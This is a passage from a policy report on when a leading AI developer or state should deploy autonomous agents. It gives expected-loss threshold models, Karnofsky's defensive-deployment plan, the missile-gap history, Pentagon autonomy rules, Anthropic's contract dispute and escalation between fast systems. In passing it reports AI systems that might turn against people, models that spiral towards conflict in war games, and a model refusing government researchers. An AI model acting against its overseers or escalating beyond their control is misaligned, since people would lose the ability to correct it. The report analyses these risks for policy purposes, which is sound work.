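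Disclosure can also increase the pressure to use agents. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal work, competitors may do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving sensitive figures only to regulators, or to outside reviewers who agree to keep them secret. That might satisfy the leader's own government, but a rival state would still have to take the leader's word.

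## Uncertain leads and deploying agents as a precaution

A leader also has to rely on what its rivals disclose to judge how far behind they are. The estimate that puts the United States about nine months ahead of China rests partly on guesses about unreleased models, and it can't rule out a secret project or a recent theft. A leader unsure of its lead could take unnecessary risks with agents when it is far ahead, or hold them back just as a rival is about to overtake it.

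### A threshold for holding back

A simple rule shows how the choice depends on the odds. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that a rival is close enough to overtake a leader that holds back, X the loss if that happens, and Y the added risk from fielding agents, measured as the average harm to expect from them. Suppose for now that fielding agents would prevent the whole loss. Holding back then costs qX on average and fielding agents costs Y, so holding back is better only when

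q < Y/X.

With X = 50 and Y = 5, the threshold is 10%. A leader that puts q at 20% expects to lose 10 by holding back and 5 by deploying its agents, so it should deploy them. If better intelligence about its rival lowers q to 5%, the expected loss from holding back falls to 2.5, and the leader should wait even though its agents are as dangerous as before.

With the same numbers, a leader that puts q at 20% would gain 4 from finding out for certain whether the rival was close. It would then deploy agents only when they were needed, which would lower its average loss from 5 to 0.2 × 5 = 1. The gain is largest, at 4.5, for a leader exactly at the threshold, and is only 0.45 for one that puts q at 1%.

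Agents may prevent only part of the loss. If they prevent a share f of it, the leader that fields them still loses (1 − f)qX on average, and the rule becomes

q < Y/(fX).

The threshold rises to 20% if the agents prevent half the loss, and to 40% if they prevent a quarter. If they prevent less than a tenth, the leader should hold back even when it knows a rival is close.

The gain a leader forgoes by holding back has the opposite effect. If deploying agents would also bring the leader a gain of G, then Y − G replaces Y in the rule. With G = 3 and full prevention, the threshold drops from 10% to 4%. If G exceeds Y, the leader has a reason to deploy agents whatever it believes about its rivals.

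### Karnofsky's case for defensive deployment

Ten years after defining tools and agents, Karnofsky (2022) returned to this problem in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* He imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able, within a year, to build AI capable of automating much of science. Magma has between six months and two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy anything similar. It faces an "action risk", that its own systems will turn against people, and an "inaction risk", that it will hold back and a less careful developer will release something at least as dangerous. In the rule above, Y stands for the action risk and qX for the inaction risk.

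His answer includes *defensive deployment*, which means deploying agents to guard against what rivals, attackers or other AI systems might do, rather than for direct gain. The table lists the jobs he had in mind. The last column is this report's judgement, based on his earlier definitions.

| Job | What the AI would do | Would a tool be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Find and patch security holes before hostile systems use them | Partly, since people could apply the patches more slowly |
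| Monitoring | Look for signs of dangerous actions by AI systems or their users | Only where people have time to respond |
| Economic competition | Make it harder for hostile systems to gain money and influence | Mostly not |
| Safety research | Find ways to control more capable systems | Partly |
| Coordination | Design ways for companies and governments to check on each other, and demonstrate the risks | Mostly |
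| Enforcement | Help governments detect and stop forbidden projects | Partly |
| Advice | Suggest plans and arguments for slowing the race | Yes |

A cautious leader could therefore start on much of this list without agents. Karnofsky suggested that Magma might use limited systems for some of the work, such as ones trained to produce plans that people approve of and rarely or never rewarded for the plans' results.

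This kind of defence works only if Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Karnofsky called this "a moving target", because other developers keep improving. Each deployment would give Magma time to build better safe systems, which it would then deploy. A company that adopted defensive deployment would therefore have to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

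The second post, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), argues that until Magma can trust its systems, it should work on safety and security, seek agreements with other companies to slow down, and gather evidence about the danger. It should deploy agents defensively only when it has good reason to think they are safe. Karnofsky could imagine a case for deploying a system that might be catastrophically unsafe because others were about to release something worse, but he thought this should be "a true last resort". On this account, having a close rival is not enough reason to deploy agents that the leader can't trust. Karnofsky's advice is no longer only about an imaginary company, since 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* introduces him as working at Anthropic.

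### Objections to fielding agents as a precaution

Almost any company could justify almost any release as a precaution, because nobody can prove that a secret rival doesn't exist, and a leader can make X as large as it likes by imagining a worse defeat. Raising X from 50 to 5,000 lowers the threshold from 10% to 0.1%, and no intelligence service could show that q was below 0.1%.

The rule is harder to abuse when the agents and the rival threaten the same disaster. Suppose that deploying agents adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, while being overtaken by a careless rival would add ten. The threshold is 1/10 whether the catastrophe kills a thousand people or a billion, because its size affects X and Y equally. A leader therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the disaster, but it can still exaggerate the rival's share of the danger and play down its own. Karnofsky wanted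 a high bar for risky deployments partly because decision-makers may be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if they act first. As a precaution, the leader could set its threshold in advance and let people with no stake in the product estimate q and Y.

Rivals may also mistake defensive measures for an attack or an attempt to race ahead. An agent that can find flaws to repair can usually also find flaws to exploit, and a foreign government can't see which its owner intends. Some of the defensive measures in Karnofsky's posts would be openly hostile. If dangerous systems seemed about to spread, governments might suppress them with cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force. He also worried that officials who heard about the danger in the wrong way would conclude they should deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals did.

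The rule can include this reaction. Suppose that agents would prevent 60% of the loss and that q is 20%. The expected loss is 10 if the leader holds back and 5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 50 = 9 if it fields agents, so fielding them is slightly better. But if the rival responds by speeding up and q doubles to 40%, the expected loss from fielding them rises to 5 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 13, and the leader would have been better off waiting.

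A further objection is that agents bring the danger they are meant to prevent. *AI as a Trojan horse race* pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has poor reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are doing the same. The comparison is persuasive if developers can't tell trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones, and much weaker if they can, which is why Karnofsky's plan depends so heavily on testing agents before deploying them.

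Even trustworthy agents might not protect anyone. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that it remains uncertain whether AI that does what its owners want could stop hostile AI of similar power. A leader using the rule is therefore uncertain about f as well as q. If there is a real chance that f is close to zero, the threshold should be high.

### Disclosure between rivals

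The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, apart from its reaction to agents. In practice the rival is also guessing, and what it believes about the leader affects the risks it takes. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* models both sides' guesses. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, it gives each of two states a random capability between 0 and μ and lets each trade safety for performance. The best performer doesn't always win, however. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

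1 / (1 + e<sup>−m(k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)</sup>),

where e is again 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, state 1 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. Low values suit early research, where luck matters a lot. High values suit a technology that improves on an existing one.

Risk generally rises with m, because a higher m makes cutting corners more likely to pay off. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state thinks it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one suspects it is behind and gambles. Disclosing capabilities discourages such gambles when the gap is wide, but it also makes close races fiercer. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, disclosure lowers the overall risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6.

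Modern AI mostly improves on existing methods, which suggests a fairly high m. Two companies a few weeks apart might therefore race harder if each could see exactly how close the other was.

In a second version of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. The race is then more dangerous, because each side can be harmed by the other's carelessness and so gains less from its own caution. This version fits agents better, since a trailing developer's agents can also cause a serious accident.

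Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare their results with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. The four cases make the model easier to follow, but they were picked to illustrate it and don't test it.

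The model also assumes that each state's capability and budget are fixed, that both know m, and that a disaster harms them equally. Most importantly, it assumes that neither state chooses what to reveal. The model compares a world in which everyone knows the truth with one in which they don't, so it can't predict what happens when a state claims to be ahead. Such a claim may be a bluff, as it was in the missile race.

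### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap". *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes what followed, relying largely on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research organisation RAND. The US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories made missiles "like sausages".

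He was bluffing. By Ellsberg's account, a secret American estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the mistaken American fear of being behind may have brought forward the building of these missiles by around five years.

American planners had greatly overestimated q. But X included a surprise nuclear attack, so even a modest q would have justified building missiles. One reader of the essay argued that Belfield was judging the planners with hindsight. Belfield agreed that their actions between 1957 and 1959 were defensible, but replied that accurate information would have been very useful to them, and that the build-up did not stop when they got it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Like the Manhattan Project, the program continued after the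 fear that started it had passed, so better intelligence will reverse a decision only if leaders are still willing to change course.

Secrecy helped prolong the mistake. The Army and the Navy doubted the missile gap existed, but their views were dismissed, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. A company that shows its evidence about rivals to only a few executives could make a similar mistake, because the people best able to correct it would never see the evidence.

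In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let the Soviets know Washington had seen through their bluff. In the model, public knowledge of such a wide gap should have calmed the race. But nine days later the Soviet Union carried out the largest nuclear test in history, and a year later the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to both events. The model leaves out humiliation, which a leader in the race would do well to consider when deciding how to prove how far ahead it is.

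Leaders can also underestimate their rivals. Belfield mentions that American experts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Another reader objected that the essay drew its lessons only from cases of exaggerated fears. Belfield answered that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to measure which mistake is more common. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that a leader can be badly wrong about its position, but it doesn't justify assuming that rivals are weaker than they look.

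Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that American laboratories and policymakers had the same fear about AI, that China would take the lead if one country slowed down. The measured gap makes that unlikely in the next few months, though not over several years. AI may also be harder to check than missiles were. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may spend heavily trying to match it.

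### Ways to verify a lead

Belfield suggests several signs that a rival has started an all-out effort. Its leading researchers may stop publishing, its government may spend more, and its computing centres may grow or be used differently. Spies can provide further evidence. These signs are better evidence of how hard a rival is trying than of what its models can do, so a leader also needs tests of the models themselves.

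Outside evaluators have made the most progress. Government institutes in Britain and the United States could test Chinese models such as Kimi K3 in 2026 because the developers had released them. But a worried leader most needs to know about the models a rival hasn't released, and evaluators can't test those without the rival's permission. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, which shows that outsiders can work inside a leading laboratory, but only Anthropic could give them that access.

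Accounting for computing power could put an upper limit on how far ahead a secret project might be, because training a large model takes many chips. Karnofsky suggested building chips that let others monitor how much they are used, or even shut them down. Countries could then trade access, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over each other's territory. He called the idea speculative in 2022. The figures for 2026, including the Institute for Progress's, are still outsiders' estimates. Even an exact count would miss a rival that had stolen a model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

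Exchanges between governments have only begun. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. Immediately afterwards, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, in which the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing called them an "AI" dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

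Washington could learn through an incident channel that a Chinese system had gone wrong, but not how capable the system was. Shared testing methods would help more if both sides also disclosed their results, because each could then compare its models with the other's. Bessent, however, spoke only of exchanging practices, not test results.

Military contacts are at a similar stage. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that the American side gave no details of any specific agreement. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have used it little since.

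## Military and security demands for machine-speed action

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. If people can't approve a response in that time, a state may need systems that act on their own, even if its rivals are far behind in AI. This pressure would differ from the displacement threat described earlier, which came from rivals' agents, because even a missile without AI can sink a ship.

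### The time an attack leaves

Against a moving weapon, a person has roughly

time to decide = (distance at first sight − distance of the last safe interception) / speed − time the defence needs to aim and hit.

In an invented example, a missile flies at 300 metres a second. The crew first sees it 15 kilometres away and must hit it at least 3 kilometres away, and their interceptor needs 10 seconds. That leaves them 12,000/300 − 10 = 30 seconds to decide. They would have the same 30 seconds against a drone flying at only 40 metres a second if they first saw it 2 kilometres away and had to hit it at least 400 metres away. An officer who needs six seconds to check and approve each target can approve five in that time, so if the attacker sends 20 drones, 15 get past. With three more officers, the defenders could approve all 20 targets, but the attacker could then send 40 drones.

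A state that is years behind in AI can still build or buy fast missiles and cheap drones, and the leader's better AI doesn't slow them down. Better AI might still help an attacker coordinate its drones, and might help the leader detect an attack sooner. Spotting the missile at 27 kilometres instead of 15 would give the crew 70 seconds instead of 30.

Other security tasks leave more time, and the attacker's AI matters more in them.

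| Task | Time to respond | What sets the pace | What a longer AI lead gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and drone defence | Seconds | Speed and number of incoming weapons | Earlier warning and better aim, but little extra time |
| Cyber defence | Minutes to hours | Speed of the attacker's software, including models anyone can download | Months in which to repair flaws first |
| Targeting and planning | Hours to days | How fast the enemy decides and moves | More time for people to check |

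### Weapons that fire without approval

Armed forces automated missile defence long before modern AI. American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, although the crew can stop it.

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but its operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage.

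The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive never clarifies what level is appropriate.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. By the second review, the weapon must have passed through realistic tests that account for enemy countermeasures. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request instructions from the operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

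Some examples show where the line falls:

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft that an operator has chosen | Not needed, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a sudden or massed missile attack | Not needed |
| The same gun, with permission to fire at people | Needed |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any enemy tank it finds | Needed |
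| Software agent that attacks an enemy's network | The directive doesn't apply |

The exemption for the ship's gun covers defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where the argument from speed is strongest, and allows only equipment as a target. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. As the military buys more drones, it will be able to use more autonomous weapons to defend them without a senior review.

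In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the military had no other autonomous weapons ready for development, or its programmes had stayed within the exemptions to avoid the review. In both cases, the leading military power at the time had fast defences without adopting autonomous weapons for general use.

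That may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to raise concerns about a rapid update and ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or left operators less room for judgment.

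### Cyber defence

Software attacks are slower than missiles but much faster than they used to be. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would give defenders most of a day to respond. If an agent completed it in two hours, and the defenders took an hour and a half to notice it and another 45 minutes to confirm the attack and approve a response, they would be 15 minutes too late.

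In this case the attacker's AI does affect how much time the defender has, but how countries rank in AI may not. Open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by only about half a year, and criminals can download them as easily as governments can. A state two years ahead of every rival government would still have to defend itself against attackers using those models.

A lead is more useful before an attack begins. If the leader's model can find flaws six months before attackers' models can, people have time to approve the repairs. If it found 6,000 flaws in a government's systems, 50 engineers who each checked and approved five repairs a day would finish in 24 working days. The leader would then have used its lead to make those systems safer with tool AI, although this still depends on everyone installing the repairs and does nothing about intruders who are already inside.

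The Pentagon requires a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to software functions critical to security or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction behind this requirement, which took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats all AI-written code as unverified. The instruction covers only software development, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may respond to a cyberattack by itself. Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle that either, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

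### Speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy that demands speed almost everywhere. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. One of the strategy's seven lead projects develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

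Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, yet his department doesn't believe it can wait. But the strategy conflates how fast a military adopts AI with how fast it must act under attack. Most of its measures concern adoption, which is a race against rivals, and a longer lead should make that race less urgent. The strategy also includes no estimate of either risk that Hegseth compared, so it is weak evidence of what security requires, though good evidence of what the department wants.

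Targeting and planning usually leave time for people to make the decisions. If AI proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the checks take 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight-hour days, which a large military can staff. But some targets, such as a missile launcher that moves every ten minutes, will have moved before the check is finished. And if the enemy's agents replan a campaign every hour, the staff's daily plan will be out of date before anyone carries it out. A leading state whose rivals have no such agents can keep its people in charge of targeting and planning for longer.

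However, the approvals may become a formality. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, argues that the software running the kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. A person may approve every strike and still have little influence if the software has found, ranked and matched all the targets.

Much of the delay the Pentagon complains about comes from paperwork. In a recent memorandum on defence against drones, reprinted in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), it tells officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk. It aims to cut one kind of approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks, and generally allows 10 days for legal reviews. The rules for using the weapons stay the same,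 so a military can get defences into service much sooner without removing anyone from a decision to fire.

The department's larger plans point towards more autonomy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This is evidence of how much damage cheap drones can do, but not that they need to act autonomously, since people can fly them remotely. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the command is still a concept, planned for October 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported further deadlines in December.

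Oversight has not grown at the same pace. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's guidelines, but three of the 10 officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The team that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole programme, and some were at an early stage.

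### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Hegseth's strategy also required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of military contracts.

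Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won one case. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that a federal judge in California found that the first designation was unlawful retaliation. The law behind it concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court permanently blocked its use against Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind it covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's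 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

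Neither court decided whether the United States needs fully autonomous weapons. The fear of a refusal in mid-operation is a reason to want a dependable supplier, and it would apply equally to a tool that an officer consults before every strike. The dispute does show that a developer may lose its military business if it won't allow its model in autonomous weapons, and that it can't stop the government from buying from a competitor.

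The June memorandum made this position harder to hold. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. A developer far ahead of its competitors could therefore keep some bargaining power, since the military would have no equal substitute.

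### Whether speed decides wars

If a faster military could win a war outright, even a small chance that a rival would build one might force a leader to field agents. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that it could. He is a political scientist who considers what AGI would do for the first military to have it. Such a system would certainly decide faster than people, but in his view several things limit what that is worth:

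- A nuclear-armed enemy could still retaliate, and no rational government would gamble on destroying every one of its weapons first.
- Every advance provokes a response. In Ukraine, both sides answer drones with jamming equipment and with netting.
- Weapons don't last long under heavy fire, so a fast army still has to wait for factories to replace them.
- Defeating an army doesn't settle what happens next. The United States had all the force it needed in Afghanistan and Iraq, and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

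Weisiger concludes that the first country to use such AI would gain less than people expect. If he is right, a leader risks less by waiting than Hegseth's strategy implies. But his argument is mostly about winning wars, and a crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile needs an automatic defence whether or not speed decides the war. He also thinks AI could outperform people most clearly in cyber conflict, although it could not reliably get into computers that aren't connected to any network.

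He adds that AI can provide many of the benefits of speed well before it reaches human level. Rivals with weaker AI can therefore have them too, so a lead in general ability gives little protection against fast weapons. For the same reason, the leader can build fast defences without its most capable models.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* makes a case for "restraint" in a different sense, a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad. On this view, a rival's progress in AI matters only if it threatens the security of the United States itself, and nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely. Such a policy would relieve some of the pressure for fast defences, since a country with fewer ships and bases near its rivals has fewer to protect from sudden attack. But the essay suggests replacing military personnel with drones at an increasing rate and doesn't recommend holding back AI, so a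 government could follow its advice and field more agents than before.

### Escalation between fast systems

A fast defence can also start the war it is meant to prevent. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play through strategic contests and react to each other's moves. The experiments suggested that AI agents could in future trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models that can identify the risk of escalation may spiral towards conflict. Leaders might be afraid to take back control because events would be moving too fast for them. Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal. He ran only a few scenarios, and no government has handed its strategy to such a system.

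Speed matters even if machines are no more aggressive than people, because it magnifies whatever tendency the systems have and leaves people fewer chances to correct it. Suppose each side answers every move with one that is 10% stronger. Two moves a day would make the confrontation 1.1<sup>2</sup> = 1.21 times as intense by the evening, when officials on both sides could still calm it down. Fifty moves a day would make it 1.1<sup>50</sup> ≈ 117 times as intense before anyone met to discuss it. If each answer were instead 10% weaker than the last, the same 50 moves would reduce the intensity to under 1% of its starting level.

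Knight Capital's faulty trading program caused heavy damage in 45 minutes, but an exchange can cancel trades and halt the market. No outside authority can step in that way between two armed forces. The last resort would be a call between governments, and Washington and Beijing have barely used their military hotline.

A military lead helps if the leading state uses it to slow an exchange of attacks. The exchange moves only as fast as its slower side, so a state that can withstand a first strike can require a person to approve every counterattack. A weaker rival may not be able to wait for that approval. If it fears losing its forces to a surprise attack, it has more reason to let machines retaliate, and a growing American lead could increase that fear.

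### Narrow automatic defences

Missile defence requires a system that is allowed to fire without waiting for human approval, but the system doesn't need to do many kinds of work. The crew decides beforehand what the weapon may fire at, where and for how long. A ship's gun that finishes its task in one short burst is barely an agent, since it doesn't pursue a goal over many steps. Aguirre's proposal allows narrow agents, so it would permit much more capable defences than this gun.

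Even a narrow system can make fatal mistakes. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A rule that allows automatic fire only at equipment doesn't protect the people inside that equipment. Narrow defences are safest where few friendly or civilian craft pass, such as around a warship at sea, and most dangerous near a busy airport.

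Defenders of a computer network can choose actions they can undo. If a successful intrusion would do 100 times as much damage as disconnecting a suspicious machine, it makes sense to disconnect the machine automatically whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 1%. This gives the people on duty time to investigate, and someone can reconnect the machine an hour later. The leader has given its software permission only to disconnect machines.

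Attackers will learn how such a system behaves. Directive 3000.09 accounts for this in autonomous weapons, and requires proof that engineers can reprogram one quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Between attacks, a leader could use its best model as a tool to find weaknesses in its own defences and propose changes, with people approving each one. Its lead would help because a stronger model should find more of the weaknesses before an enemy does.

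This approach works less well for a hospital or a power grid, where disconnecting the computers that run it may cause the disruption the attacker wanted. To keep them running, the defenders would have to find the intruder, remove it and repair the damage while the attack continued, and a fixed rule can't do all of that. If the attacker's agent changed its methods every few minutes, a general agent might be the only defence that could keep up.

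## Companies and governments as leaders

A developer that stops work for six weeks loses at most six weeks of its lead. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Six weeks is almost half the lead of a company that is three months ahead, but only about 15% of the United States' lead over China, which is roughly nine months.

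A government can therefore hold back autonomous agents for longer than a company can without losing its lead. Whether either would do so depends on how it pays for computing power, who can overrule its leaders, what it can do to its rivals and how long its commitments last.

### How agents pay for a company's lead

Companies pay for computing power with money from sales, loans and new shares, and lenders and shareholders provide money mainly because they expect sales. The best evidence is in Anthropic's accounts, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before its first public sale of shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Customers' payments therefore exceeded the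 computing bill, whereas they had covered only half of it in the first half of 2025.

Agents probably account for much of that growth. An agent that works on a task for an hour uses the model far more than a chatbot answering one question, and many customers pay by usage. A typical group of Anthropic's customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier.

Anthropic's revenue also depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would be selling only models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. Many customers would keep using those models if no one offered a better one, but someone soon would, because OpenAI is only weeks behind. Anthropic warned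 investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

Anthropic's computing contracts leave little room for a drop in sales. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity was running, which it expected in December. That is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year. Revenue has grown since. The quarterly growth rates that Yeni Şafak gives imply about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month, and the SpaceXAI contract would take 55% of that.

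By a rough calculation, Anthropic could go about three years without selling agents. This assumes that agents brought in half its third-quarter revenue (an invented share), that it lost all of that half, and that it had been breaking even before. It would then lose $34 billion a year, and the SpaceXAI contract could raise the loss to as much as $71 billion. The three-year estimate uses the larger loss. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's cash before the share sale at $131 billion, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the sale on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion. Anthropic could survive without agents for much longer than it could stay ahead, because it would have no money for the next generation of computers and investors would have little reason to provide it.

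Not all of the figures are equally firm.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | From the prospectus |
| Anthropic's computing costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | From the prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Calculated from reported growth rates |
| Anthropic's computing contracts since late 2025 | At least $417 billion | Press account of the prospectus |
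| The same, with conditional and planned contracts | Up to $807 billion | Unconfirmed tally by *The New York Times*; the company may never spend some of it |
| Anthropic's share sale | $81.3 billion | Press report after the sale |
| Anthropic's value before the sale | $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion | Unconfirmed estimates |
| Meta's planned share sale | Up to $95 billion | Announced aim, not money raised |
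| OpenAI's share sale | Postponed to 2027 | Unconfirmed press report |

Other leaders are raising money too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes Meta's planned sale and a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX will lease chips and servers. But Meta and Google have large advertising businesses, while Anthropic earns nearly all its income from AI. Commercial leaders with advertising income are best placed for restraint, because they could hold back their agents and still buy chips. Google doesn't seem inclined to use that advantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

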